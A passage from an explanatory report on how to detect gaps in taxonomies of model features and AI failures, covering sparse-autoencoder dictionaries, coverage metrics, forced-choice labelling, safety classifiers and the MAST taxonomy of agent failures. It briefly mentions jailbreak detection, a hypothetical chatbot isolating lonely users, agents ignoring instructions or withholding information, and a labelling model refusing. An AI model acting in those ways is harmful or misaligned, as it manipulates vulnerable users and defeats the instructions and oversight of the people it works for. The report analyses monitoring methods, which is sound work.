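Only the tench class became much worse matched. For the other nine classes, the mismatch between the best features and the class changed by no more than 0.012. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one badly matched class among many well-matched ones could indicate a novel concept. But an analyst needs labelled photographs of tench to see this, and so must already have the concept. The method can therefore confirm a suspected gap but is little help in finding one nobody has thought of. The tench was also the easiest of the ten classes to separate from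 the others, so the results might be quite different for a subtler concept.

### Typos raise the signal too

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, did nearly the opposite by making text unfamiliar without changing its subject. They trained a small language model and its dictionaries on TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories with practically no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how a word split into tokens. They then gave a growing share of the words one typo each by swapping neighbouring letters, substituting a nearby key or changing the capitals.

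Stories with more typos activated more features. At layer 6, stories with a typo in every word activated nearly 30% more features than stories with none. Reconstruction error often rose as well. Yet scrambling some of the letters in a story about a lost dog doesn't change what the story is about. Adding "misspelled word" to the taxonomy as a new concept would explain only a few of the extra features.

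Unlike the tench, which was new only to the dictionary, the typos were also new to the language model, so its activations on misspelled text were probably abnormal. There may have been no missing concept for a better dictionary to learn.

Suresh and colleagues combine error and feature activity in what they call an energy score:

energy = ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ s + Σ fᵢ log((1 − pᵢ) ÷ pᵢ)

Here, s is the median squared error on the training text, fᵢ is the strength of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature fires on the training text. Rarer features get more weight. The weight is about 6.9 for a feature that fires one time in 1,000 and zero for one that fires half the time.

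| Text | Average energy score |
|---|---|
| Clean TinyStories | 527.9 |
| Modern poetry | 558.0 |
| TinyStories with typos in half the words | 568.7 |
| Shakespeare | 600.4 |

Modern poetry surely contains concepts that simple stories lack, yet it scored lower than misspelled simple stories. An analyst who ranked texts by this score to find missing concepts would therefore look at the typos first. The score also reveals little about reconstruction error in particular. A clean token with a typical error gets about 1 from the formula's first term, so nearly all of the 527.9 seems to come from the features.

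The score detects unfamiliar text well when the change is large. With typos in 80% of the words, a threshold two standard deviations above the clean average caught 99.8% of the misspelled samples and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the clean ones. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations reduced false alarms to 0.2% and detection to 88.6%. With typos in only 20% of the words, a random misspelled sample scored higher than a random clean one about 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In a search for missing concepts, however, all the misspelled samples detected this way would count as false alarms.

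The task was harder with text that was less artificial. Suresh and colleagues used extra features to tell which jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) had worked on Llama 3.1 8B and which had failed. Their detector misclassified about a third of each group.

The signal is still worth monitoring even when there is nothing to add to the dictionary, because it can serve as a warning that a model will perform badly. When 5% of the words in a set of exam questions had typos, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and more features fired as the typos increased.

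### Using dictionaries to detect unfamiliar images

Out-of-distribution detection means deciding whether an input is unlike a model's training data. Two groups have used dictionaries to do this for image classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Both look at which features fire and how strongly, and ignore reconstruction error.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) trains a dictionary on each of several layers and stores the average feature strengths for every class. After the classifier assigns a class to a new image, the method flags the image if the cosine similarity between its features and that class's averages is too low. *Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) uses only the classifier's final summary of the image. It takes the features that are usually strongest for the assigned class and checks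 whether the image activates them in the usual proportions.

Both groups set the threshold so that 5% of familiar images trigger a false alarm, then count how many unfamiliar images go undetected. The table gives their results for vision transformer classifiers on the five collections of unfamiliar images that both used. Oh and colleagues consider the first two collections close to ImageNet's classes and the other three distant.

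| Collection | Missed by Karmacharya and colleagues | Missed by Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (close) | 83.8% | 82.4% |
| NINCO (close) | 47.8% | 48.1% |
| OpenImage-O (distant) | 26.9% | 26.0% |
| Textures (distant) | 20.2% | 30.4% |
| iNaturalist (distant) | 15.2% | 17.8% |

These error rates matter even more when new concepts are rare. Suppose 100 photographs in a stream of 10,000 belong to new classes as hard as those in SSB-Hard. A detector that misses 83% of them finds 17 and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar photographs, so only about one in 30 of its flags is correct.

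Oh and colleagues found a likely reason for the misses. The classifier labelled some iNaturalist photographs of plants as plant pots. These photographs activated the plant-pot features, though more weakly than real plant pots did, and barely activated the rosehip features. An unfamiliar image activates features of the known class it most resembles, much as the missing tench did, so its activation pattern looks less unusual the closer the resemblance is.

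Many flags also have nothing to do with new concepts. Karmacharya and colleagues designed their method to catch altered images of known classes as well, such as corrupted photographs. The layer where an image stands out is not enough to tell whether it shows a new class or an altered version of a known one. Early layers were best at detecting both Textures, a collection of new classes, and corrupted pictures of known classes. The final layer was best for both the new classes in NINCO and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of known classes.

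Feature names don't distinguish the two causes either. Karmacharya and colleagues had one AI model name the features and judge whether the names of the most active ones fitted each image. The names fitted familiar images better than images of new classes or altered images of old ones. A run of badly fitting names is therefore another sign of unfamiliar input, but the input could be either a new class or an altered example of an old one.

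### Training a second dictionary on the errors

A detector can show that an input is unusual, but an analyst still has to work out what the dictionary lacks. Koriagin and co-authors (2025) took a more constructive approach by training a second dictionary on the first one's errors. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the first dictionary on text from a specialised domain and store each error e.
2. Train the second dictionary to approximate e with a few features of its own. Call its output ê.
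3. Use x̂ + ê as the new reconstruction, and measure FVU and the model's prediction loss on fresh text from the domain.
4. Read the texts on which each new feature fires and try to name it.

If the new features have clear names and the model predicts the domain's text better with them, the first dictionary was probably missing concepts. The first dictionary stays fixed, so the new features are trained only on what it left unexplained. This makes the result easier to interpret than a comparison of two separately trained dictionaries, such as O'Neill and colleagues' general and clinical ones, because separately trained dictionaries may divide the same material in different ways.

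It is important to check both the names and the predictions. The second dictionary could improve predictions just by correcting a regular error in the first, such as reconstructions that are too short, and its features would then have no clear meaning. A clearly named feature may also add nothing if the first dictionary could already express that concept by combining its existing features.

A second dictionary also makes more features active on each token, which tends to lower the error on any text. Training another dictionary of the same size on errors from general text controls for this. Suppose the medical dictionary cuts the error on medical text from 30 to 22 (27%), while the control cuts the error on general text from 20 to 17 (15%). Extra capacity could then account for about half of the medical improvement. A second control could use general text with added typos. If a dictionary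 trained on errors from that text reduced the error by as large a percentage as the medical dictionary did, a large reduction would not be good evidence of missing concepts.

The tench experiment would be a good test of the whole procedure. Researchers could take a dictionary trained without tench, train a second one on the first one's errors for all ten classes, and see whether a tench feature appears.

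### Is there a correct set of features?

A dictionary can be missing a concept only if there is some set of concepts it should contain. Leask and co-authors (2025) argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that dictionaries do not converge on one correct set of units. They moved features from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace existing features, while others improved the reconstruction when added, which means the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

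But when Leask and co-authors trained another dictionary on the large dictionary's directions, many of them broke down into recognisable parts, so they were not basic units either. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If a small dictionary has features for those parts but none for Einstein, it is unclear whether it lacks a concept.

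Suresh and colleagues cite this work and a study by Paulo and Belrose for the finding that dictionaries trained on the same data learn different features if they start from different random weights. A concept could therefore have its own feature in one dictionary but not in another just because their starting weights differed.

Suresh and colleagues reply that individual features may vary, but together they cover much the same space. They repeated their typo experiments with dictionaries trained from three other random starts and got nearly identical energy scores. This is a good defence of totals such as the energy score, and probably of FVU. It does not help an analyst identify which concept is missing, because that depends on the individual features.

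Zhang and colleagues take a different approach. They define a concept as a set of examples, such as all the photographs of tench, and ask whether any feature or group of features picks out that set, which requires no correct list of features. They tested 15 such sets: the ten Imagenette classes and five sets of sentences from Yelp reviews, one for each star rating. Among ReLU dictionaries, a combination of features gave the best match for 13 of the 15. Across both ReLU and top-k dictionaries, a single top-k feature gave the best match for 12. The same concept can thus have its own feature in one dictionary and be spread over several in another, as Leask and co-authors would expect, but researchers can still measure how well each dictionary captures it.

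Leask and co-authors suggest choosing a dictionary's size to suit the task. If a monitor has to recognise mentions of Einstein, its dictionary has a gap when no feature or small group of features detects them reliably, while a "scientist" feature might be enough for a general map of topics. Their objection is strongest against counting the concepts a dictionary lacks, because the count would depend on which larger dictionary served as the standard. A still larger one would probably add more concepts, many of them finer divisions of those already on the list.

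## How is the share of outputs that fit no category measured?

An analyst can look for gaps in outputs more directly than in activations, by counting the items that no category fits. The usual measure is coverage:

coverage = items with at least one named category ÷ all items

The remaining items make up the "other" rate, so the two shares add up to 1. The hypothetical chatbot monitor puts 300 of 10,000 conversations in "other", so its coverage is 97%.

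Zou, Ye and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *Revisiting Classification Taxonomy for Grammatical Errors* to compare four taxonomies of English learners' errors. Human annotators, with help from language models, labelled the same 487 errors under each taxonomy. The 1973 taxonomy covered 69.8% of the errors, the 1974 one 16.0%, the 2017 one 97.9% and the 2023 one 92.4%. The researchers warn that adding categories does not guarantee better coverage. New categories help only if they fit errors that the old ones missed.

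An item that fits at least one category counts as covered, even if it also contains something that fits none. Suppose an agent ignores its instructions and also fails in a way that nobody has named. The run counts as covered, although the second failure has no category. Splitting each run into single failures before labelling avoids this problem.

### Keeping "other" apart from the rest

Items can end up without a named category for at least five reasons, and only the first is direct evidence of a gap:

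| Label | Meaning | What the analyst can do |
|---|---|---|
| Other | The item is clear, but no category fits | Look for a missing category |
| Unclear | There is too little information to choose | Find more context |
| Out of scope | The item does not belong in the data | Leave it out of the total |
| Refused | The labelling model declined to answer | Ask a person or another model |
| Invalid output | The model's answer is not on the list | Fix the format and run it again |

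Suppose the 300 conversations in the monitor's "other" category consist of 120 that fit no category, 90 unclear, 50 out of scope, 25 refused and 15 invalid. Excluding the 50 that are out of scope leaves 9,950 conversations in total. The "other" rate is then at least 120 ÷ 9,950, or 1.2%. If the 130 unclear, refused and invalid conversations also fit no category, the rate would be 2.5%. The original figure of 3% is above this range.

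The 25 refusals may matter out of proportion to their number, because a labelling model is probably most likely to decline the most disturbing conversations, and some of those could involve a harm that is missing from the list.

Wang (2026) used separate labels for unlisted categories and missing information in *What Do We Expect from LLMs?*, a study of 14,767 papers that introduce or update tests for language models. An LLM read each paper and filled in seven fields, including the subject area tested and how the test is scored. For subject area, 566 papers (3.8%) are labeled "other", which means a specific area that is not on the list. Labels for missing information include an unclear or unreported source of test material, which applies to 35 papers, and an unclear scoring method, which applies to 17. Another 31 papers have at least one field that is empty or failed an automatic check of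 the LLM's answer.

Wang also removed 1,424 papers that did not meet the study's criteria and 185 whose eligibility was unresolved. An analyst who added these to the "other" papers would get 2,175 of 16,376, or 13%, and might conclude that the list of subject areas was much worse than it is.

The 3.8% may overstate the other rate in the coverage formula. A paper can have several subject areas, so some of the 566 may also have a named one and would count as covered. The 3.8% also relies on the LLM's labels, so it may differ from the true out-of-taxonomy rate. Wang found that 99 of 100 randomly sampled papers belonged in the study, but did not measure how accurately the LLM had assigned subject areas.

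### Coverage by similarity

Analysts can also estimate coverage without assigning labels. An embedding model turns text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. The analyst compares each item's list with the list for every category name, usually by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. An item counts as covered if its highest similarity reaches a chosen threshold.

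Fereidouni, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Security and Privacy Taxonomy Generation from Mobile App Reviews*. They took about 600,000 app reviews that mentioned privacy or security, had an LLM extract the passages describing a concern, and extended an expert taxonomy to fit them. They then compared each passage with the taxonomy's most specific categories, using a default threshold of 0.6. They also reported coverage at four other thresholds, both for their own taxonomy and for rivals, including one built with an earlier method called SCYCHIC:

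| Threshold | Their taxonomy | SCYCHIC taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 94.8% |
| 0.6 | 98.5% | 54.9% |
| 0.7 | 85.4% | 7.2% |
| 0.8 | 37.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 3.0% | 0.0% |

The same taxonomy leaves 1.5% of the passages uncovered at a threshold of 0.6 and 63% at 0.8. Neither figure means much alone, because neither threshold marks the point at which a passage fits a category. Comparing taxonomies at the same threshold is safer, and the paper's taxonomy had the highest coverage at all five thresholds. But its lead over SCYCHIC was 5 percentage points at 0.5 and 78 at 0.7, so the apparent size of the improvement depends largely on the threshold.

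This kind of coverage also favours long lists, because an item needs only one close match, so adding a category can raise the score but never lower it. Fereidouni and colleagues measured coverage on the same passages they had used to build their taxonomy, which makes a high score easier to reach.

An item can also be worded like a category without fitting it. "This app shares my location without asking" and "this app always asks before sharing my location" could both score well against a category called "location sharing", but only the first is a complaint. To set the threshold, an analyst can have people label a few hundred items, choose the threshold that best matches their labels, and test it on a second set. Even without a good threshold, the analyst can use the scores to decide which items to read first.

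Labelling by category also has an unwritten threshold for how loosely an item may fit before the labeller chooses "other". *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents trying to reach a consensus settled on a midpoint. The case did not match any single mode in MAST, a taxonomy of 14 agent failures, so the paper assigned it to the closest one, mode 2.4. The paper describes this mode as agents drifting into different interpretations of a target, but MAST defines mode 2.4 as information withholding. A stricter labeller would have labelled the case "other", which would have lowered the measured coverage.

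### Coding new data with an old taxonomy

High coverage of the data used to build a taxonomy is weak evidence that it misses little, because its builders can keep adding categories until nearly everything fits. A stronger test is to apply the unchanged taxonomy to data its builders did not use, and let labellers answer "none" when no category fits.

MAST is a good subject for this test because several groups have applied it to new material. Cemri and colleagues developed it from 150 records of agent teams at work. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in such teams, uses fixed rules to match each failed action to a MAST mode. It adds two categories, one for the limits of a single agent, such as faulty reasoning, and one for failures caused by earlier failures. Reasoning errors and these knock-on failures dominated the results for all five models tested. Under the original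 MAST, much of what went wrong would have been classed as "other" or assigned to an ill-fitting mode.

Comparing two lists of categories can show which categories one lacks, but not what share of outputs it misses. Shekkizhar and colleagues list 20 failure modes for agents that act for different people or organisations, and seven have no counterpart in MAST. Those seven could account for 2% of failures or 80%, so MAST does not necessarily cover 65% of failures. Categories that seem to correspond can also conflict. MAST treats withholding information as a failure, but an agent negotiating for a seller fails if it reveals the lowest price the seller would accept.

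Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), from the group behind MAST, now argue in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* that any list written in advance will have gaps, because some failures depend on a system's particular roles or tasks. They had LLMs derive separate lists of failures for six domains. The average Jaccard similarity between two lists was only 0.14. This is the number of codes the lists share divided by the number of distinct codes across both, so two lists of 20 codes with five in common would score 5 ÷ 35, or 0.14. Some of the difference could come from LLMs naming the same failure in different ways.

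Their method accepts a new list only if four LLM annotators apply it consistently to runs they have not seen and coverage is at least 0.70. The check is rough because each round uses five runs and may leave up to 30% uncovered. But a list with gaps can still be useful. A coding agent solved 60% of a set of programming tasks when it reflected on its mistakes in free text, 68% when it used MAST, and 70% when it used a list derived from its own runs.

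### Comparing 65 types of failure with MAST's 14

The most detailed comparison is in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, October 2026). An agentic workflow is a process in which a language model plans a task, uses tools and adapts to the results. The researchers collected 397 failures from academic papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report bugs. An LLM that had not seen the taxonomy split each GitHub discussion into single failures, called episodes, and people checked the splits. The researchers built an initial list of failure types from the papers and added a type when several GitHub episodes showed the same unlisted problem. The final list has 65 types, such as misuse of a tool, badly formatted input and the failure of an outside service.

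They then looked for a MAST counterpart for each of the 65 types. Types without one accounted for 63% of the GitHub episodes and 67% of the failures from papers. All 14 MAST modes corresponded to at least one type.

Matching whole types is quick, but it treats every episode within a type alike. Li and colleagues therefore also judged 50 random episodes individually and found 39 (78%) that they thought MAST could not express. Under the type-level mapping, 33 of the same 50 episodes (66%) did not fit. The two methods agreed on 36 episodes.

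A sample of 50 leaves considerable uncertainty. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate it for a proportion p in a sample of n:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.78, n = 50 and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval runs from about 65% to 87%. *CooperBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that work together, applies the same formula to a check of its LLM labels. Human experts agreed with 48 of 50 labels, which gives an interval of 86% to 99%. Both intervals account only for chance variation in sampling, not for mistakes by the people judging the sample.

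The published totals are enough to work out where Li and colleagues' two methods disagreed:

| | Type has no MAST counterpart | Type has a MAST counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| MAST cannot express the episode | 29 | 10 |
| MAST can express the episode | 4 | 7 |

The methods disagreed on 14 episodes, or 28%. Their totals differ by only six because some disagreements cancel out. Two methods with these totals would agree on about 59% of episodes by chance, so the observed 72% is only modestly higher. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is about 0.32.

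The right-hand column is the most worrying for anyone who relies on a type-level mapping, because MAST could not express ten of the 17 episodes that the mapping treats as covered. A type's counterpart may fit only some of its cases. If the 50 episodes are typical, 88% of the GitHub episodes without a counterpart and 59% of those with one are outside MAST, which raises the estimated share outside MAST from 63% to about 77%. This correction is also uncertain, because the 14 disagreements would split at least as unevenly as ten to four about 18% of the time even if neither method were more likely than the other to count an episode as outside MAST. The comparison is good evidence that MAST misses most of these failures, but the mapping does not reliably identify which ones.

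### How much is explained by MAST's narrower scope?

Unlike MAST, Li and colleagues' taxonomy covers agents working alone and failures caused by something outside the agent, such as an online service that stops responding. Failures with outside causes account for 568 of the 1,196 GitHub episodes. If MAST covers none of these, they make up about three-quarters of the episodes it misses, and excluding them as out of scope would reduce the uncovered share from 63% of all episodes to about 30% of the remaining 628.

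Outside causes explain less of the gap for the failures from papers. Only 100 of these 397 failures have outside causes, while about 266 belong to types without a MAST counterpart. Even if all 100 are among the 266, MAST has no counterpart for about 56% of the other 297. These figures rely partly on an LLM's judgment of what caused each failure. Some of the remaining gap probably reflects MAST's focus on teams, since an agent can make a bad plan or misread a screen when working alone.

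Li and colleagues' own list also includes general types for episodes with too little evidence to identify the exact problem. The general type for outside causes contains 6.4% of the GitHub episodes. These episodes are closer to "unclear" than to "other", so counting them as failures that MAST has no category for would overstate its gaps.

Data can also fall outside a taxonomy's scope because of how people found the failures. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) studies an agent system in everyday operation and includes failures that triggered no alarm and were discovered hours to months later. MAST comes from benchmark runs, where a failure usually shows up as an unfinished task or a wrong answer. If MAST covered few silent failures, that would therefore be a good reason not to use it alone to monitor a deployed system, but it would not show that MAST serves its original purpose poorly.

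### Weighting by severity

Coverage counts every item equally, although one unclassified serious harm may matter more than a thousand unclassified greetings. An analyst can account for this by giving each item a severity score:

severity-weighted other rate = total severity of items in "other" ÷ total severity of all items

Suppose the monitor puts 300 of 10,000 conversations in "other" in each of two weeks, so the unweighted rate is 3% both times. Severity is 1 for an ordinary flagged conversation, 0.01 for a harmless greeting and 1,000 for a serious new harm. In the first week, all 300 are greetings, and the severity-weighted rate is 0.03%. In the second week, 299 are greetings and one is the serious harm, and the weighted rate is 9.4%.

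The result depends heavily on the severity scores. If the serious harm scored 100 instead of 1,000, the second week's rate would be about 1%. Nobody can say exactly how many greetings matter as much as one serious harm, so separate counts, such as 299 trivial conversations and one severe one, are often clearer.

The labelling model or a person has to judge the severity of each item in "other" separately, because the item has no category from which to take a score. Reviewers can then read every high-severity item and a random sample of the rest. If they instead read 50 random conversations from the second week's 300, they would have a one-in-six chance of seeing the serious one.

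Some published measures give more weight to common items instead. Fereidouni and colleagues score how novel each category in their taxonomy is, then weight the scores by the number of passages each category covers. A category with 10,000 passages therefore has a thousand times as much influence as one with ten. This makes sense for summarising what most app users complain about, but a rare and dangerous problem would barely change the score. Zou and colleagues recognise that common grammatical errors can overshadow rarer ones that matter more for teaching, but their coverage formula still gives each individual error equal weight.

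## How do forced choices and broad categories hide gaps?

A new kind of harm can become common without raising the "other" rate. Forced-choice labelling has no "other" option, so items that fit no category are put in the nearest one. When a category is broad enough to include the new harm, the items are labelled correctly, but the category's total doesn't show them separately.

### A new harm in 5% of conversations

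Suppose the twelve-category monitor receives 9,500 flagged conversations a week, and the company has removed the "other" option, so the labelling model must assign each one a named hazard. The chatbot then starts drawing lonely users away from their friends, which adds 500 flagged conversations a week, or 5% of the new 10,000 total. The labelling model puts 200 under suicide and self-harm because the users are unhappy, 200 under specialized advice because the chatbot is acting as a counsellor, and 100 under sexual content because the conversation has turned romantic.

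| Category | Before | After | Growth | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 2,000 | 2,200 | 10.0% | 21.1% → 22.0% |
| Specialized advice | 2,400 | 2,600 | 8.3% | 25.3% → 26.0% |
| Sexual content | 1,600 | 1,700 | 6.3% | 16.8% → 17.0% |
| The other nine | 3,500 | 3,500 | 0% | 36.8% → 35.0% |

If these counts normally vary by 10% from week to week, no category leaves its usual range. An analyst who averaged over a few months would notice the growth, but each increase has an ordinary explanation, and nothing in the table suggests that the three share a cause. With an "other" category and a perfect classifier, the count for "other" would have risen from about 300 to 800.

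The labels in this example are wrong, so a person who checks them can find the problem. About 9% of the conversations labeled suicide and self-harm now don't belong there, and a reviewer who read 50 at random would expect to find four or five of them. Checking labels doesn't reveal a gap inside a broad category. The classifier correctly labels the new scam as a nonviolent crime every time, so an audit would find no errors in those conversations.

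### The dispute over facial expressions

Long before anyone used language models as labellers, psychologists argued about forced choice in studies of whether people everywhere recognise the same emotions in faces. Participants usually chose one word for each photograph of a face from a list of six to ten emotions. Ekman (1999), in *Facial Expressions*, reviewed such studies from 21 countries. The majority chose the expected word for happiness, sadness and disgust in all 21, for surprise in 20, for fear in 19 and for anger in 18. Ekman ran some of these studies himself and admits he is not a disinterested judge.

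In *Is There Universal Recognition of Emotion from Facial Expression?*, Russell (1994) questioned the method on several grounds, including its use of preselected photographs of posed faces. According to Schiano, Ehrlich and colleagues (2000), his main objection was to the response format. Someone who thinks a face looks frustrated, for example, may have to choose "anger" because "frustration" isn't an option. If most people do the same, they will seem to agree that the face shows anger.

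Ekman replied that if the words had nothing to do with the faces, people would have disagreed about which to choose. This is a weak defence, because people can also agree on a word that only nearly fits. His better evidence comes from studies in which people used their own words. In one, by Russell and two co-authors, Canadians, Greeks and Japanese described photographs of six emotions. The most frequent word was the expected one in 17 of 18 cases.

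Frank and Stennett (2001), in *The Forced-Choice Paradigm and the Perception of Facial Expressions of Emotion*, tested the objection to forced choice by adding the option "none of these terms are correct". People still agreed on the standard expressions at rates above chance, and adding four more emotion words did not change this. But the artificial agreement on incorrect words disappeared, and people chose "none" for a novel expression.

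These results are compatible if forced choice has little effect on items that belong on the list but hides those that don't. *The effect of forced choice on facial emotion recognition*, a study of 33 people, rejects the concern about the format. It reports that participants identified 68% of fearful faces and 94% of happy ones, with the other emotions in between. But high accuracy on six listed emotions doesn't show how people would label a face expressing an unlisted one. Whether emotions are universal is a separate, contested question. Russell (2017), in *Emotion Recognition*, points to later studies in Papua New Guinea and Mozambique in which most people did not match faces to emotions as predicted.

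### Do language models choose "none of the above"?

Frank and Stennett's participants used the "none" option when they needed it, but language models do so less reliably. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, gave 28 models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and replaced the correct answer with "None of the above". Accuracy fell by 30% to 50%. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. When "None of the above" replaced a wrong answer instead, scores stayed close to normal, so the phrase itself did not cause the drop.

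In an earlier study that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average scores also fell when "none" was the right answer, from 0.61 to 0.42. The models' scores fell much less in mathematics than in subjects such as business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can work out a sum first and then check whether the result is among the options, whereas in ethics it has to compare the options with one another. Labelling a conversation is more like the ethics case, because the labeller usually hasn't worked out an answer before it reads the categories.

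These models are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) tested six models on questions about videos. The models gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero even after the researchers removed the right answer, and mostly chose a plausible wrong answer.

The most recent test shows that a lot depends on how wrong the remaining options are. Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, studied three decision models, which return a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. They were TypeSafe's Jev, Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Each received lists with no correct option except "none of the above":

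| Wrong options on the list | How often the models chose "none" |
|---|---|
| Random tools or passages | 93–100% |
| Passages originally listed with the question | 79–88% |
| Articles of law in human rights cases where no article was violated | 7–37% |

The legal cases are also hard because the model has to judge whether a violation took place, so some of the errors probably come from bad legal judgement rather than a tendency to avoid "none". Even so, the models easily rejected options unrelated to the question and did worse when the options were plausible.

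New harms usually resemble old ones. If the monitor's classifier caught misfits at the rates in the table's second row, it would put 395 to 440 of the 500 new conversations in "other". At the rates in the third row, it would put only 35 to 185 there. An "other" category could therefore work well in a test with absurd examples and still miss most conversations involving a new harm that looks like self-harm.

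The wording of the option also matters. A small Llama model answered 32% of Tam and colleagues' questions correctly when the option was "None of the above", and 13% when it was "Answer not found".

GPT-6 Luna Decisions refused to answer for 46% of Munot's lists of random options but for fewer than 5% of the other lists. When Munot resent one refused request with a "none of the above" option added, the model answered. A company that discards refusals as technical failures could therefore lose evidence of a gap.

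A category's position on the list may also affect where misfits go. When Munot offered five identical copies of a correct option, d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions chose the first copy between 76% and 98% of the time. If two categories fit some conversations equally badly, such a model might put nearly all of those conversations in whichever category comes first. That category would then grow more than in the worked example, partly because of the order of the list.

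### What safety classifiers do with an unlisted harm

Many safety classifiers follow a pattern set by Llama Guard, an open model from Meta. The classifier's prompt contains a list of hazard categories, which the operator can replace. The classifier decides whether a message is safe and, if it isn't, names the categories it falls under. A message can get several categories or none, so this isn't strictly forced choice, but a message with none counts as safe.

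The small classifier in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) gives each of seven categories a separate score between 0 and 1. It flags a category when the score reaches a threshold, normally 0.5. It has no category for other harms, and if it flags none of the seven, it outputs "safe".

A "safe" label is worse than an "other" label for finding gaps. If the monitor screened a million conversations a week, 500 cases of emotional dependence that triggered no category would be mixed in with about 990,000 harmless conversations, and nobody reads those. The individual category scores could help, because a conversation that scores 0.4 for both self-harm and harmful advice is more suspicious than one that scores 0.01 for everything. But the classifier's output leaves out scores below the threshold,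 so a company that stores only the output loses this evidence.

A model trained on another model's labels can inherit its gaps. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts and trained smaller models to reproduce those labels. If Llama Guard labelled an unlisted harm as safe, the smaller models would learn to do the same, except where the researchers overrode its labels. The researchers also excluded disinformation, attempts to manipulate the model's instructions, and misuse of tools that run code. They added one harm that no public standard covers, leaks of confidential company information, but put it in the same category as privacy and intellectual property.

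Benchmarks give even less opportunity to record something new, because developers usually write or select prompts for each hazard in advance. AILuminate has twelve hazard categories but no "other" category, and a chatbot's score doesn't measure harms for which nobody wrote a prompt. SalamahBench does have an "Others (harm)" category, but it mixes harms that the other categories miss with harms they already cover.

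Researchers can also lose useful evidence when they discard items in a catch-all category. In *What's Up, Doc?*, Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues (2025) had an LLM assign each of about 11,000 health conversations to exactly one of 21 specialties. The LLM also had to give every message at least one code, and it generally used the "out of scope" codes when it was uncertain or nothing else fitted. The researchers then dropped conversations in which more than half of the user's messages were coded "out of scope". This removed irrelevant material, but it may also have removed health questions that fit the taxonomy poorly.

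A second catch-all, "Other Health Request", covered about 10% of the data, and for this one they read a random sample of 100. Several themes recurred that could each have been a category, including the use of AI in medicine, the legality of treatments in different countries, and the benefits and harms of vaccines and masks. An "other" category is useful mainly because someone can read what was put in it and find missing categories.

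### What 24 categories folded together in four countries

The clearest evidence about broad categories comes from real ChatGPT histories. For *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 people through Clickworker, a website for paid online tasks: 557 in India, 246 in Brazil, 243 in Nigeria and 206 in Pakistan. Each participant exported their complete ChatGPT history, and a script on their own device removed names and contact details before the upload. The resulting dataset has 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026.

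The researchers sorted the conversations by topic in two ways. First, an OpenAI model assigned each conversation to one of the 24 categories that Chatterji and colleagues had developed at OpenAI, based on at most its first five exchanges. Then, separately for each country, software clustered similar conversations without a list of topics, and language models proposed and checked names for the clusters. This produced 50 clusters for India, 45 for Nigeria, 36 for Brazil and 53 for Pakistan, covering 91% to 95% of each country's conversations.

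The fixed list gives a familiar picture. Its broad groups put 28.8% of conversations under Practical Guidance, 22.0% under Seeking Information, 21.5% under Writing and 8.5% under Technical Help, which is close to OpenAI's figures for the world. The clusters show more of what people were actually doing:

| Cluster | Country | Share of the country's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness | Brazil | 9.2% |
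| Health and wellness | India | 8.0% |
| Urdu–English translation | Pakistan | 7.2% |
| Current affairs | Nigeria | 7.0% |
| Online earning | Pakistan | 5.9% |
| Online earning | India | 5.7% |
| Self-reflection and emotional conversations | Brazil | 5.5% |

Health was the largest cluster in India and Brazil, and translation was the largest in Pakistan. Religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan. Under the fixed list, Writing and Technical Help made up 45% to 50% of work conversations in every country, while the clusters separated job applications, professional emails and social media posts.

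Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude that the fixed list folds these uses into generic categories. The 24 categories are only partly at fault, because they already include health, translation and personal reflection. The fixed list also ranked Brazil highest for health and Pakistan highest for translation. An analyst who reports only the broad groups hides those uses, and reporting all 24 figures would show them. Online earning and religion are better examples of gaps, because neither has its own category. The list partly captures Urdu–English translation, since it records translation but not the languages.

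The clusters can also hide topics. To compare countries, the researchers grouped clusters into ten themes by searching their names for keywords. Religion appears as a theme only in Nigeria and Pakistan, but Indian and Brazilian users very likely asked about it too. Their questions may be scattered across clusters with other names. The shares also depend on where the researchers drew the boundaries. Health makes up 9.2% of Brazilian conversations as a single cluster and 17.3% as a theme.

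The sample probably exaggerates some uses. The researchers acknowledge that people who do paid tasks online are more likely than most to ask how to earn money online. They checked 194 conversations by hand to test other labels, such as whether a conversation was for work, but did not check the topic labels this way. The shares are therefore better evidence that these uses are common in this group than of exactly how common they are in any country.

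### Reasons to keep a short, closed list

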